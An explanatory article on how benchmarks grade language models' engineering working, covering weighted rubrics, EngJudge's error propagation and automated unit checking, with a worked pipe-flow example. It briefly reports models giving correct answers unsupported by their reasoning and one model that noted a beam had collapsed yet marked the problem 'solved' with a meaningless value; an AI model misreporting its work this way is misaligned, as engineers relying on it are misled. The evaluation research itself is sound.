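# Grading the Working of Language Models' Engineering Calculations: Units, Regime Validity and Physical Plausibility

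## Why grade the working of an engineering calculation and not only its answer?

Language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, can do many of the calculations that engineers do by hand, such as finding the pressure a pump must supply, the load at which a beam collapses, or the heat that reaches the nose of a vehicle re-entering the atmosphere. Researchers measure this ability with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with known answers. The simplest way to grade a model on a benchmark is to compare each final number with the known one. Some researchers now grade the working too, using the checks that engineers apply to each other's calculations. They check whether the units are consistent, whether each formula applies under the given conditions, and whether the values are physically possible.

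Engineers routinely review the working of calculations. The Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory's procedure for calculations requires enough detail on methods, assumptions, inputs and units that another qualified person can verify the result "without recourse to the originator". A language model's solution often reaches its user without such a review.

### The basic terms

A derivation is the chain of steps from the given data to the final answer. In engineering, these steps usually produce intermediate quantities that someone else can check one at a time, and *ENGTRACE* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark built on that fact. Process grading scores the steps, whereas outcome grading scores only the final answer. The same distinction applies when training models. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) reports that early methods for teaching models to reason mostly judged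 final answers, which gave a single coarse signal for a long chain of steps.

A rubric is a written list of criteria with a description of what earns each score. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to educational measurement. A rubric for model outputs has the same purpose as one for student essays. It is meant to turn an unspoken judgement of quality into criteria that different markers can apply in the same way. Some rubrics score each criterion separately, and others go further by reducing every criterion to a yes-or-no question.

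Benchmarks have many solutions to grade, so they usually apply the rubric with an LLM judge, a language model prompted to score another model's solution. The judge often compares the response with a reference solution, a worked solution that the graders accept as correct. This helps a good deal. Gull and colleagues cite evidence that, without a correct reference, LLM judges agree with experts mainly on questions the judges could answer themselves.

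A learned verifier, or process reward model, does a similar job to a rubric, but it learns from labelled steps to predict whether a new step is correct. The labels come from people or from an automatic estimate of how often solutions that continue from a given step reach the right answer. The verifier's criteria are implicit in its training, so an engineer cannot read and dispute them as they could a rubric's.

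### A worked example: water in a smooth pipe

Water flows at an average speed of 1.5 m/s through 100 m of straight, smooth pipe with an inside diameter of 50 mm. The water's density is 998 kg/m³ and its viscosity, a measure of how strongly a fluid resists shearing, is 0.001 Pa s. How much pressure does the water lose to friction over the 100 m?

The solution starts with the Reynolds number, which compares the inertia of the moving fluid with the viscous forces that hold it back:

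Re = ρVD/μ = 998 × 1.5 × 0.05 / 0.001 ≈ 74,900

Here ρ is the density, V the average speed, D the bore in metres and μ the viscosity. The units cancel, so Re is a pure number. Below a Reynolds number of about 2,000, the fluid moves in orderly layers, which engineers call laminar flow. Above about 4,000, the flow is turbulent, full of small eddies. Laminar and turbulent flow are two regimes, ranges of conditions in which different sets of formulas hold, so the Reynolds number determines which formulas to use next. At 74,900, the flow in this pipe is well inside the turbulent regime.

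The next step is the friction factor f, another pure number, which expresses how strongly the pipe wall resists the flow. For turbulent flow in a smooth pipe engineers can use the Blasius formula:

f = 0.3164 × Re^(−0.25) = 0.3164 / 16.54 ≈ 0.0191

The formula is a fit to measurements and has no term for wall roughness. It matches measurements best for Reynolds numbers below 100,000, as *Turbulence intensity and the friction factor for smooth- and rough-wall pipe flow* (2016) notes. This pipe is smooth and its Reynolds number is below that, so the formula applies.

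The last step is the Darcy–Weisbach equation, which turns the friction factor into a pressure drop Δp:

Δp = f × (L/D) × (ρV²/2) = 0.0191 × 2,000 × 1,123 ≈ 42,900 Pa, or 42.9 kPa

L is the length of the pipe, L/D is that length in inner diameters, and ρV²/2 is the dynamic pressure of the water, about 1,123 Pa. A solver who doesn't round intermediate values gets 42.95 kPa, so an outcome grader has to allow some tolerance even in a problem this small.

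### How a final answer can mislead

Suppose a solver skips the first two steps and assumes a friction factor of 0.02. The pressure drop comes out at 44.9 kPa, less than 5% too high. Many graders would accept that answer, even though the solver never determined whether the flow was turbulent. *Do VLMs Reason Like Engineers?* (Wasiq, Tawseeq and colleagues, 2026) presents EngJudge, a stage-by-stage grader that deducts no marks for accuracy when the final value is within 5% of the reference.

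A language model can also reach a right answer by recalling or guessing it, without a derivation that supports it. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) examines mathematics solutions in which a model jumps to the correct result from reasoning that does not lead to it. The researchers stopped the model from writing any working and checked whether the correct answer was among its most probable answers. It was there for 83% of the problems where the full solution had contained such a jump, compared with 63% of those where a right answer had rested on some other kind of faulty working. So the model often had access to the answer before it did any reasoning. Textbook engineering problems with published answers seem open to the same thing.

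*TPS-CalcBench* (Zheng, Qiao and Huang, 2026) is a benchmark of hand calculations for the heat shields of hypersonic vehicles, which fly at more than about five times the speed of sound. One task was to prove that certain pressure and force coefficients stop depending on the Mach number (the speed as a multiple of the speed of sound) when that number becomes very large. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 gave a tidy proof of the right conclusion, but it used a theory of small disturbances that works at moderate supersonic speeds and breaks down at very large Mach numbers. The LLM judge gave this proof 20 points out of 100 and gave 100 to GLM-5's proof, which used the hypersonic theory. Both proofs end in the same sentence, so a grader that compared only conclusions would have marked both correct.

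The opposite failure, a wrong answer from mostly correct working, is more ordinary. A solver who does everything right in the pipe problem but forgets to halve ρV² in the last line reports about 86 kPa. Outcome grading gives this the same zero as a random number, although the Reynolds number, the regime and the friction factor are all correct. Gull and colleagues found that the wrong answers of the weaker models they tested still contained about half of the reference solution's intermediate values, and engineers who read a sample of wrong answers attributed most of them to calculation slips.

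Solutions also go wrong at different steps, and the final number doesn't show which. Wasiq and colleagues show a fluid mechanics solution that starts from a wrong assumption, which leads to the wrong equation. The integration that follows is coherent but uses the wrong coefficients. A marker who scored each step separately and averaged the scores would take marks off the integration, where the model did nothing wrong. Anyone who wants to repair the solution or the model needs to find the wrong assumption.

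### Why the route matters to the next user

The working of an engineering calculation matters even when the final answer is right, because engineers seldom use only that answer. They also take other values from the same sheet and reuse the method on the next pipe.

The other values in a solution can be badly wrong even when the final answer is nearly right. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (Yang and Wang, 2026) gives an example in which a curved metal strip is fixed at both ends and a force presses on its middle until it snaps through to the opposite curve. The paper compares a textbook shortcut, which describes the bending with a single simple shape, with a full solution that combines 2,000 shapes. The shortcut came within 0.3% of the force at which the strip snaps, but it missed the bending moment at the fixed ends by 68%. An outcome grader that checked only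 the force would pass the shortcut solution, and an engineer who used its bending moment to size the clamps would get them badly wrong.

The assumed friction factor of 0.02 does similar harm when somebody reuses the method. For a liquid with the same density as water but a hundred times the viscosity, the Reynolds number falls to about 750, the flow is laminar, and the correct pressure drop is about 192 kPa. The shortcut still gives 44.9 kPa because it ignores viscosity. Even a correct intermediate value needs working that shows how it was defined. Many chemical engineers use the Fanning friction factor, which is a quarter of the Darcy factor used here, and copying a bare "0.0191" into a formula that expects the Fanning factor puts the pressure drop out by a factor of four.

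Zheng and colleagues conclude from such cases that, in safety-critical design, a model that gives a plausible but unjustified number is more dangerous than one that refuses to answer. The reasoning is that a refusal makes the engineer look for the value elsewhere, while a plausible number gives the engineer no obvious reason to doubt it. This argument is strongest when nobody will recompute the value later.

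Another reason to grade the working is that final answers no longer reliably distinguish the best models. Gull and colleagues ran eleven models on their problems, and the top five scored between 0.969 and 0.988 out of 1 on final answers. Only three of the ten pairs among those five differed by more than chance would explain. The derivations differed more in how many of the intermediate values they showed and how often their displayed arithmetic was wrong.

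Even so, outcome grading takes little effort and can be very exact. Yang and Wang kept a problem only if two independent solvers agreed on every numerical answer to one part in a million, and a simple program then compared the models' numbers with those answers, without a judge. Process grading is usually less certain, because the judge can be wrong and a valid derivation that differs from the reference may lose marks for omitting values it never needed. Reporting the two scores separately, as Zheng and colleagues do, is sensible because a gap between them is informative.

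### Three checks that fail separately

The checks on units, regime and plausibility catch different mistakes. In the units check, a grader follows the units through every step and looks for mismatched quantities or wrong conversions. The regime check compares the problem's conditions with each formula's applicability conditions, the stated tests that a problem must pass before anyone may use the formula. The plausibility check compares a value with physical limits or an independent rough estimate. A calculation can pass any of these checks and fail another. Someone who applied the laminar formula to the water pipe would still get an answer in consistent pascals, and someone who chose the right formula could still enter the bore in millimetres. A value of 44.9 kPa looks reasonable for a pipe whose regime nobody has checked.

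A model can even calculate a physical limit precisely and still answer a problem that exceeds it. In *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*, Yang and Wang (2026) gave models problems about steel beams with loads set at known distances beyond plastic collapse, the point where a beam can no longer carry its load. In separate questions, they asked for the collapse load. Three models calculated it with a typical error of no more than 0.014%, yet each rejected at most 2 of the 20 impossible beams. In one case, Anthropic's Opus 5 noted in its reply that the load was 30% beyond collapse, but still marked the problem "solved" and gave a value for the bending moment left in the beam after unloading, which has no valid value for a collapsed beam.

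### What most benchmarks score

Most engineering benchmarks still score the final answer or the response as a whole, as Gull and colleagues found in their review of the field. SuperGPQA, a large set of graduate-level questions from 285 disciplines, and EEE-Bench, which covers electrical engineering, both score final answers. Naser, Bani Awwad and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reasoning and Instruction (ERI) Benchmark*, cover nine fields of engineering with 57,750 records and rate responses on a five-point scale. The strongest models they tested averaged above 4.3. They list inconsistent units among the silent failures that worry engineers in industry, but a reader cannot tell from such an average whether responses lost points for inconsistent units, for a formula used outside its range or for clumsy wording.

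## How is an engineer's checklist turned into a score?

Anyone who grades with a checklist has to decide how much each check is worth and how a bad failure on one check affects the total. Benchmark designers have made these decisions quite differently, so the same solution can score near the top of one scale and near the bottom of another.

### Rubrics for students' physics solutions

Physics teachers faced this problem first, and education researchers recommend that they give marks for written reasoning as well as for the answer. One reason, according to *The challenges of changing teaching assistants' grading practices* (2021), is that students who know the rubric in advance have an incentive to plan a solution, explain it and check whether the result is reasonable.

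Docktor, Dornfeld and colleagues (2016), in *Assessing student written problem solutions*, describe a rubric from the University of Minnesota that looks much like the later ones for language models. A marker gives a solution 0 to 5 points in each of five categories:

- how usefully it describes the problem
- whether it uses the right physical principles
- whether it applies them correctly to the specific situation
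- whether the mathematics is right
- whether the solution as a whole is clear and logically connected

The marker has to decide whether an error is "minor" or affects "most" of the work. Docktor and colleagues see this judgment as what separates a rubric from a checklist. Someone who knows no physics can check whether a diagram is present, but usually only a physicist can judge how serious an error is.

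The marker can also label a category "not applicable" if the problem doesn't call for it or the solver doesn't need it. Experts do much of the early analysis in their heads and rarely write down a plan, so with this label their short solutions need not lose marks for omitting those steps.

The Minnesota group did not design its rubric for grading. *Resource Letter RBAI-2* (2018) suggests that teachers look at how often each score occurs in each category across a class, which shows where students are weak without adding the category scores together. Rodenhausen and Moore did design a physics rubric for grading, with eight criteria, in *Reliability and Validity of an Introductory Physics Problem-Solving Grading Rubric*. Designers of language-model benchmarks want to rank models, so, like teachers who must give grades, they need a single score for each one.

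### TPS-CalcBench: a weighted sum

Zheng and colleagues began by asking what a senior engineer would check to decide whether to trust a junior colleague's calculation. They came up with eight criteria, listed here in the order she would check them.

| Label | Criterion | What the judge checks | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | Formula selection | The governing equations are the right ones | 0.20 |
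| G2 | Parameter identification | The solver read and used all the given values correctly | 0.15 |
| G3 | Unit consistency | The units stay consistent throughout | 0.15 |
| G4 | Calculation accuracy | The arithmetic and algebra are correct | 0.15 |
| G5 | Physical plausibility | Intermediate and final values are physically reasonable | 0.10 |
| G6 | Assumption justification | The solver states and justifies the key assumptions | 0.05 |
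| G7 | Result interpretation | The solver explains what the result means physically | 0.10 |
| G8 | Presentation clarity | The solution is well organised and easy to follow | 0.10 |

The weights rest on engineering judgement. Formula selection has the largest weight because careful arithmetic cannot correct a wrong equation. Assumptions have the smallest because Zheng and colleagues argue that they affect how much to trust a result, not whether it is correct. This is a little odd, since the paper also describes unstated assumptions as the main source of silent errors when engineers work together.

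The LLM judge is Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview. It receives the problem, the reference solution, the model's response and a prompt containing the rubric. The prompt tells it to act as an aerospace professor marking a student's work. The judge scores each criterion 0 (absent or incorrect), 1 (partly correct) or 2 (fully correct), and the prompt gives an anchor example for each score on each criterion. For formula selection, a wrong or missing equation scores 0, the wrong variant from the right family of equations scores 1, and the correct equation scores 2. The judge returns the eight scores with a short reason for each and a list of the major errors.

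The process score S for one solution is a weighted sum:

S = 100 × (w₁ × s₁/2 + w₂ × s₂/2 + … + w₈ × s₈/2)

Here s is the judge's score on a criterion and w is that criterion's weight. The weights add up to 1, so S runs from 0 to 100. A model's headline result is the average of S over the solutions that the judge successfully scored.

A separate outcome score covers the final number. An answer within 1% of the reference scores 1.0, one off by 1% to 10% scores 0.7, one off by 10% to 50% scores 0.3, and anything further away scores 0. If a problem asks for several quantities, each has its own weight. A program also records whether the unit is right, but reports this separately, so a wrong unit does not change the score for the number.

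The water pipe from the previous section shows how the answer score and the process score can differ. The solver who assumed a friction factor of 0.02 was less than 5% off and gets 0.7 for the answer. Suppose the judge gives this solver 1 for formula selection, because the Darcy–Weisbach equation is right but the friction formula is missing, and 0 for assumptions. The process score is then 85. The solver who did everything properly except forgetting to halve ρV² reported twice the correct pressure drop and gets 0 for the answer. If the judge takes one point off for calculation accuracy and finds no other fault, the process score is 92.5. It seems about right that the second solver has the higher process score, since that work is easier to repair.

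### What a weighted sum lets through

In a weighted sum, a high score on one criterion makes up for a low score on another. A solution that uses the wrong formula but is perfect in every other respect loses the 20 points for formula selection and scores 80. A correct solution with full marks on G1 to G5 but nothing for assumptions, interpretation or presentation scores 20 + 15 + 15 + 15 + 10 = 75. The wrong solution scores higher than the correct one because a good explanation and a tidy layout are together worth as much as the right equation.

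Half marks can also be generous. A solver who puts the Fanning friction factor into the Darcy–Weisbach equation has used the right family of formulas but the wrong variant, and loses 10 points. If the judge finds no other fault, the solution scores 90, even though its pressure drop is a quarter of the true one and its outcome score would be 0.

The problem also affects how Zheng and colleagues count right answers with bad working. They treat a process score of 70 or more as good working, so a solution passes if its only fault is a wrong formula. A wrong formula alone could bring the score below 70 only if formula selection had a weight of more than 0.30.

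In practice, a wrong formula probably lowers the marks on other criteria too. GPT-5.2's Mach number proof, which rested on the wrong theory, scored 20. With formula selection at zero, the other criteria were still worth up to 80 points, so the judge must have withheld 60. The result is sensible, but it came from the judge's discretion, not the weights. Another judge could have applied the rubric literally and given the same proof a much higher score.

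The judge's totals are also hard to retrace. Claude Opus 4.5's proof for the same problem scored 90, and the only deduction the paper mentions is half the marks for G3. In the published rubric, G3 is unit consistency, and losing half of it would take off 7.5 points and leave 92.5. The paper labels G3 "Derivation Setup" in this case, so the judge may have used a different version of the rubric for proofs. For many other solutions, the criterion scores were lost because the judge's reply hit a length limit, leaving only the overall score. This happened with 160 of the 400 GPT-5.2 solutions that the judge scored.

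It is debatable whether the bare solution should have lost 25 points. Under the Minnesota rubric, a marker could decide that the solver did not need to write down the parts covered by G6 to G8. If the judge left those items out and rescaled the remaining weights, the bare solution would score 100. But the case for leaving them out is weaker for a language model than for a human expert. An engineer can ask a colleague afterwards what they assumed, whereas the written solution may be the only record of a model's working, and a model asked later could give a justification that played no part in the calculation.

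A wrong formula is easier to deal with, because a designer can add a rule that caps the whole score whenever the formula is wrong, however good the rest of the work is.

### EngJudge: deductions, caps and propagation

Wasiq and colleagues built rules of this kind into EngJudge, the grader for EngVQA, a set of 696 problems with technical diagrams from five engineering subjects. They gave the problems to models that can read both images and text. To design the grader, they first studied the mistakes of an older model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, in three of the subjects. Misused equations and arithmetic errors tended to occur in the same solutions, with correlations of 0.55 to 0.75. They concluded that a grader should mark the stages of a solution separately but not treat them as fully independent.

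The model under test has to write its solution in eight tagged sections:

1. Problem characterisation
2. Assumptions
3. Visual interpretation (what the diagram shows)
4. Equation selection
5. Logical reasoning
6. Algebraic accuracy
7. Physical interpretation
8. Final answer

A program splits the response at the tags, and an LLM judge marks each section with a prompt written for that stage. Every stage starts with 10 points. A minor error, such as a small rounding difference, costs 2 points. A moderate one, such as a mistake in converting units, costs 4. A major error, such as wrong boundary conditions (the conditions at the edges of the system), costs 7, and a critical one, such as an equation whose two sides have different dimensions, costs 10. The raw score Y of a stage is

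Y = max(0, 10 − sum of the penalties)

Some errors also cap a stage's score. A stage with a dimensionally inconsistent equation can score at most 2, and one with an invalid physical model or invalid boundary conditions can score at most 4. The paper gives two different rules for a wrong governing equation. Its table of caps allows up to 3 points, while the main text and the judge's prompt for equation selection give 0.

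EngJudge then passes low scores on to later stages. A dependency graph links each stage to the earlier ones it relies on, which are its parents. Algebraic accuracy, for example, depends on equation selection and logical reasoning. The propagated score S of a stage is

S = Y × (average of the parents' S) / 10

If the judge gives the algebra 8 points and its parents have propagated scores of 10 and 5, the algebra's propagated score is 8 × 0.75 = 6. The first stage has no parents and keeps its raw score.

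The last step combines the stages into a final score out of 10. EngJudge averages the eight propagated scores, takes off 2 points for every missing section (but does not go below zero), and multiplies the result by three factors:

Final score = (average S − 2 × missing sections) × (1 − C) × (1 − V) × P

C is the deduction for unanswered parts of the question, and V is the deduction for padding. The judge scores the whole solution out of 10 for coverage and for conciseness. Each point below 10 adds 0.1 to C for coverage or to V for conciseness, up to 0.5 each. P is 0.9 if the solution contains a physically impossible result and 1 otherwise. EngJudge calls the judge eleven times per solution, once for each of the eight stages and once for each of these three checks of the whole solution.

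Because the scores are multiplied, small deductions compound quickly. Suppose the judge gives each of the eight stages 8 out of 10, and each stage depends only on the one before it. The propagated scores are then 8.0, 6.4, 5.1, 4.1, 3.3, 2.6, 2.1 and 1.7, with an average of about 4.2. The final answer gets 1.7 points although the judge gave it 8. EngJudge's real graph has parallel branches, so scores fall less steeply there, but deductions still compound.

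A wrong equation lowers the score much more here than in TPS-CalcBench. When the equation is the only error in the same simple chain and its stage scores 0, every later stage also scores 0, and the average is 3.75 out of 10. If the equation stage scores 3, as the table of caps allows, the average is about 5.6. The paper's two rules for the same error thus give averages almost two points apart, but both are far below the 80 out of 100 that the weighted sum would give.

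The final factors are harder to defend. Consider three solutions that are perfect except for one fault each:

- The first is padded with filler. One of the judge's prompts contains an example of a correct Reynolds number calculation buried in chatty text, and scores it 3 out of 10 for conciseness. That is enough to trigger the maximum deduction, so a flawless solution written in this way ends up with 5.0.
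- The second lacks the unit on one secondary result. It can lose 4 points in the final-answer stage and 2 on coverage, which leaves 7.6.
- The third ends with a physically impossible value, such as a negative absolute temperature. The final-answer stage cannot score more than 2 and P takes off another 10%, so the solution can still get 8.1.

An engineer would surely put these in the opposite order. According to the judge's prompt, an impossible value will bring a heavy penalty for the entire solution, but the formula takes off only a tenth.

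### How to treat an error carried forward

A grader has to decide whether a mistake should count against the steps that follow it. Later steps in a calculation use the results of earlier ones, so the steps don't fit Docktor and Heller's description of a rubric as dividing a skill into "reasonably independent" categories. In EngJudge's raw scores, algebraic accuracy and the final answer have a correlation of 0.69.

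Exam markers often use a rule called "error carried forward". A student who gets the wrong value in part (a) and then uses it correctly in part (b) loses marks only in part (a). The rubric in *Self-Diagnosis, Scaffolding and Transfer in a More Conventional Introductory Physics Problem* (2016) follows a similar rule. It was made for students who looked for mistakes in their own work, and it scores invoking a physical principle separately from applying it. A student who never invokes a principle can't apply it, so the rubric makes an allowance to prevent "double penalizing".

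EngJudge, by contrast, can penalize one mistake three times. In the pipe problem, the judge might call the solver's failure to halve ρV² a moderate arithmetic mistake and give the algebra 6 points. The final answer is twice the reference value, which is a major error, so that stage gets 3. Propagation then multiplies the 3 by 0.6, because the answer depends on the algebra, and leaves 1.8. If all the other stages score 10, the average is about 8.5. A marker who carried the error forward would deduct only the 4 points for the algebra, giving an average of 9.5.

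Wasiq and colleagues defend the rule by arguing that a correct step built on a flawed one only appears correct. In their study, human evaluators preferred the propagated total to a plain average in two thirds of cases. The argument is good if the score is meant to help users judge how far to rely on the final result, because a pressure drop calculated from the wrong equation is useless even if the algebra is correct.

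Propagation works less well if the score is meant to show what a model can do or where it went wrong. In the paper's fluid mechanics example, it takes even more points off the coherent integration than a simple average would. To find the original mistake, a reader has to go back to the raw stage scores, which still separate the wrong assumption from the sound steps after it, unless the judge marked those steps down for differing from the reference.

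TPS-CalcBench has no rule for errors that carry through to later parts of a solution. Its judge can deduct points for a wrong formula only under formula selection, or deduct them again under calculation accuracy, plausibility and interpretation. This may be how GPT-5.2's proof fell to 20. Two judges who agreed about what was wrong with a solution could give it very different totals. A written rule would remove that source of disagreement, whether it told judges to deduct once or under every affected category.

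### Why EngJudge's scores are so low

Wasiq and colleagues compared EngJudge with a simpler method in which the judge reads the whole solution once and scores all eight stages in a single reply. Both methods used Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview to grade the same solutions, which were written by Gemini 2.5 Flash. The solutions averaged 8.00 out of 10 with the one-pass method and 2.87 with EngJudge.

The paper's explanation is that a one-pass judge is lenient and overlooks errors when a solution looks plausible. That is probably part of the reason, but other figures in the paper suggest it is a small part. When the judge marked each stage with its own prompt, penalties and caps, the average before propagation was 7.19, so closer inspection lowered the score by only 0.81. Propagation then lowered it by 2.16 points to 5.03, and the deductions for missing sections, coverage, padding and impossible results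 lowered it by another 2.16 to 2.87. More than four fifths of the drop therefore came after the judge had finished marking the individual stages.

Some of those later deductions are for real faults, such as ignoring half the question. Wasiq and colleagues tested how much each part of EngJudge contributes by removing one part at a time and recalculating the average final scores. They did this for Gemini 2.5 Flash and for Qwen3-VL-8B, a much smaller model whose weights anyone can download.

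| Version of EngJudge | Qwen3-VL-8B | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 1.67 | 2.87 |
| Without propagation | 2.48 | 4.12 |
| Without the coverage, padding and impossibility factors | 2.35 | 4.75 |
| Without the deduction for missing sections | 2.01 | 2.96 |

The paper calls propagation the primary source of the framework's rigour. This holds for Qwen3-VL-8B, but only by a small margin. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the three final factors matter more: removing them adds 1.88 points, while removing propagation adds 1.25. The test removed all three factors together, so it doesn't show how many of the 1.88 points were lost to unanswered questions rather than wordiness, a difference that would matter a lot to an engineer. The test also didn't include a version without the caps, so their effect is unknown.

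The shape of the graph also affects the score. If every stage depended only on the one before it, the same Gemini solutions would have averaged 4.29 before the final deductions, compared with 5.03 under the graph that EngJudge uses. Wasiq and colleagues rejected such a chain because a slip in one early stage would count against parallel work that doesn't depend on it, such as reading dimensions from the diagram. This seems right, but the paper is not entirely clear about which links the graph should contain. In one passage physical interpretation contributes to the final answer, and in another they argue against any direct link between the two, because a student can compute the right number without understanding what it means.

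Propagation had much less effect on the one-pass scores, which fell only from 8.00 to 7.63. The size of the drop depends on how the deductions are distributed. If every stage of every solution is slightly flawed, propagation cuts an average of 8 roughly in half, as it did for the chain of eights, which fell to 4.2. But if four solutions out of five are perfect and the fifth earns nothing at any stage, propagation leaves the average at 8. The one-pass judge's deductions were presumably concentrated in a few solutions or in the last stages, where they could lower few later scores.

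### EngiBench: a rubric for each problem

TPS-CalcBench and EngJudge apply the same criteria to every problem. *EngiBench* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead has a separate rubric for each of its hardest problems, which are 43 open-ended tasks from mathematical modelling contests. The tasks have incomplete information and conflicting goals, so no single correct answer exists to compare a response with.

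The rubrics cover four abilities, each worth up to 10 points: extracting the relevant information, reasoning with engineering knowledge, balancing competing objectives and handling uncertainty. The criteria for each ability depend on the problem. To write them, Zhou and colleagues gave the contest's official marking scheme to a language model, which produced a draft. Two reviewers with engineering backgrounds then checked the draft, and winners of major modelling contests settled any disagreements. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each scored every response, and human annotators reviewed and adjusted the average.

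In one task, a sheep farm has to plan how to use its pens without knowing how many ewes will conceive or how many lambs they will have. The rubric gives 10 points for handling uncertainty, with 4 for modelling the random quantities, 3 for adjusting the plan as events unfold and 3 for preparing for contingencies. One response earned 4, 2.7 and 2.5 points, or 9.2 in total.

In another task, which is closer to an ordinary engineering calculation, eight people hold a drum by ropes, and the solver has to work out how far it tilts when they pull with different forces at slightly different times. One response treated the forces as if they all lay in a plane and got 2.5 of the 6 points for three-dimensional mechanics. A reader can see from this score what was missing, which would be much less clear from a low mark for "formula selection". With that broader criterion, the judge would also have had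 to work out for itself that three dimensions mattered. But specific criteria don't guarantee strict marking. The same response got 3 of 4 points for an optimisation strategy that it had suggested but never carried out.

The overall score in these examples is the unweighted average of the four ability scores. The drum response scored 7.5, 6.5, 2 and 5.5, for an average of about 5.4. The formula has no caps or propagation, so a high score on one ability can hide a low score on another, as in TPS-CalcBench.

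Problem-specific rubrics take a lot of work. Zhou and colleagues looked at nearly 1,000 contest questions and kept only those that had official marking schemes and didn't rely heavily on complex diagrams or large tables. For textbook calculations, a worked reference solution already gives the judge the expected formula and intermediate values, so it can do part of the rubric's job with much less effort.

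Zhou and colleagues grade EngiBench's easier problems, which have definite answers, by outcome. An answer is either right or wrong, with a tolerance of 2%, and in problems that are mainly about calculation it can be right without a unit. The choice of tolerance affects the score. The pressure drop from the assumed friction factor, which is between 4% and 5% too high, would be wrong in EngiBench, but it would earn 0.7 in TPS-CalcBench and lose nothing in EngJudge's final-answer stage.

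### What an absolute score can mean

Wasiq and colleagues repeated their grading with a second judge, Qwen3-VL-32B. When grading in one pass, it gave Gemini 2.5 Flash's solutions an average of 8.86, compared with the first judge's 8.00. Under EngJudge, it gave them 0.95, about a third of the first judge's score. The same solutions therefore averaged from 0.95 to 8.86 on a ten-point scale, depending on the judge and the formula.

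A low score alone is therefore hard to interpret. Wasiq and colleagues note that neither model they tested averaged 4 in any subject under EngJudge, and take this as a sign of how difficult engineering problems are for such models. But the stages of Gemini 2.5 Flash's solutions averaged 7.19 before propagation and the final deductions, so a final score of 2.87 does not mean that 29% of the work was correct.

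The order of the two models was more stable than their scores. Both judges placed Gemini 2.5 Flash above Qwen3-VL-8B, whether they graded in one pass, in one pass with propagation or under the full EngJudge rules. This is a fairly easy test, since there were only two models and one is much smaller. Still, the result suggests that rubric scores work better for comparing solutions that the same judge graded by the same rules than for measuring quality on a fixed scale.

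An absolute score is easier to interpret when people have taken the same test. Zhou and colleagues used their rubrics to grade prize-winning contest entries and solutions by top students, which averaged about 8.7 out of 10. GPT-4.1, the best of the 16 models in their first round of tests, averaged 7.1 on the original problems. Even good human work therefore loses marks, and the model scored about 1.6 points below it. TPS-CalcBench and EngJudge offer no such comparison. Both could add one fairly easily by having practising engineers solve a few dozen of the problems and grading their solutions the same way as the models'.

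An engineer deciding whether to use a particular calculation should look at the scores on the individual criteria rather than the total, even if the total is well anchored. In TPS-CalcBench, a polished calculation with the wrong formula may score 80 while a terse but entirely correct one scores 75. The error is visible in the criterion scores, and a zero for formula selection should rule out a calculation whatever its total.

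## How can a grader check units through a whole derivation?

A rubric usually has one line for units, but that line covers three tests, and a solution can fail any one of them while passing the other two. In the pipe problem, where the correct pressure drop is 42.9 kPa, the failures could look like this:

- An equation is dimensionally inconsistent, which means that its two sides are different kinds of quantity. A solver who forgets to square the speed in ρV²/2 gets a result in kg/(m² s), which is not a pressure.
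- A conversion is wrong or missing. A solver who divides a length in metres by a bore in millimetres gets a ratio a thousand times too small.
- The final answer has the wrong unit. A solver who correctly calculates 42,900 Pa might copy it out as "42,900 kPa".

Graders don't always distinguish inconsistent dimensions from bad conversions. Zheng and colleagues use a single error type, "unit error", for both. EngJudge separates them but counts a conversion mistake as only a moderate error, even if it makes the answer wrong by a factor of a thousand.

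### Tracking dimension and scale

A dimension is a kind of quantity, such as length, and a unit is a scale for measuring it, such as the metre or the foot. In *Automated dimensional analysis for PDEs*, Habera and Zilian (2026) write each dimension as a vector of seven exponents, one for each base dimension of the SI system. The pipe problem needs only the exponents for mass, length and time. In that order, speed is (0, 1, −1), because it is a length divided by a time, and pressure is (1, −1, −2).

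The vector doesn't record which unit the solver used, so a full check also needs a scale factor, the number that converts the unit to SI. A bore of 50 mm has the number 50, the vector (0, 1, 0) and the scale factor 0.001. The grader then works through the derivation like this:

1. Give every quantity its number, dimension vector and scale factor.
2. Where the solver multiplies two quantities, add their vectors and multiply their scale factors. For a division, subtract the vectors and divide the scale factors. For a power, multiply the vector by the exponent and raise the scale factor to it.
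3. Where the solver adds, subtracts or compares two quantities, check that they have the same vector and the same scale factor.
4. Where the solver takes a sine, logarithm or exponential, check that the quantity is a pure number, with a vector of zeros and a scale factor of 1.
5. At each equals sign, compare the two sides. The vectors must match, and the numbers must match after multiplication by their scale factors.

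The table applies this to the Reynolds number, with the bore still in millimetres.

| Quantity | Number | Mass | Length | Time | Scale factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density ρ, in kg/m³ | 998 | 1 | −3 | 0 | 1 |
| Speed V, in m/s | 1.5 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Bore D, in mm | 50 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.001 |
| ρVD | 74,850 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0.001 |
| Viscosity μ, in Pa s | 0.001 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Re = ρVD/μ | 74,850,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.001 |

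The three zeros in the last row confirm that the Reynolds number is dimensionless. The scale factor shows that the solver still has to multiply by 0.001, which gives the correct 74,850. A solution that stopped at 74,850,000 would have the right dimensions but be a thousand times too large. *A Calculus for Units of Measure with Conversion* (Allen, 2026) treats a leftover ratio like this as a unit. Metres divided by feet have no dimension, but in this system a program has to convert them to a plain number before it can take their logarithm.

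The rules for fractional powers need care. *Symmetry-Constrained Language-Guided Program Synthesis for Discovering Governing Equations* (2026) allows fractional powers only of pure numbers, which works there because the method first rescales every variable to a pure number. A grader who applied that rule to ordinary formulas would wrongly reject v = √(2gh), the speed of water leaving a tank, even though the square root of m²/s² is m/s. Allen allows fractional exponents, as do Habera and Zilian.

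Dimensions can also show that a problem leaves out a quantity needed to solve it. No power of a mass is a time, so nobody can calculate a pendulum's period from its mass alone. Zheng and colleagues used a similar program check when they built their benchmark, to test whether the dimensions of the given quantities could produce the dimension of the answer.

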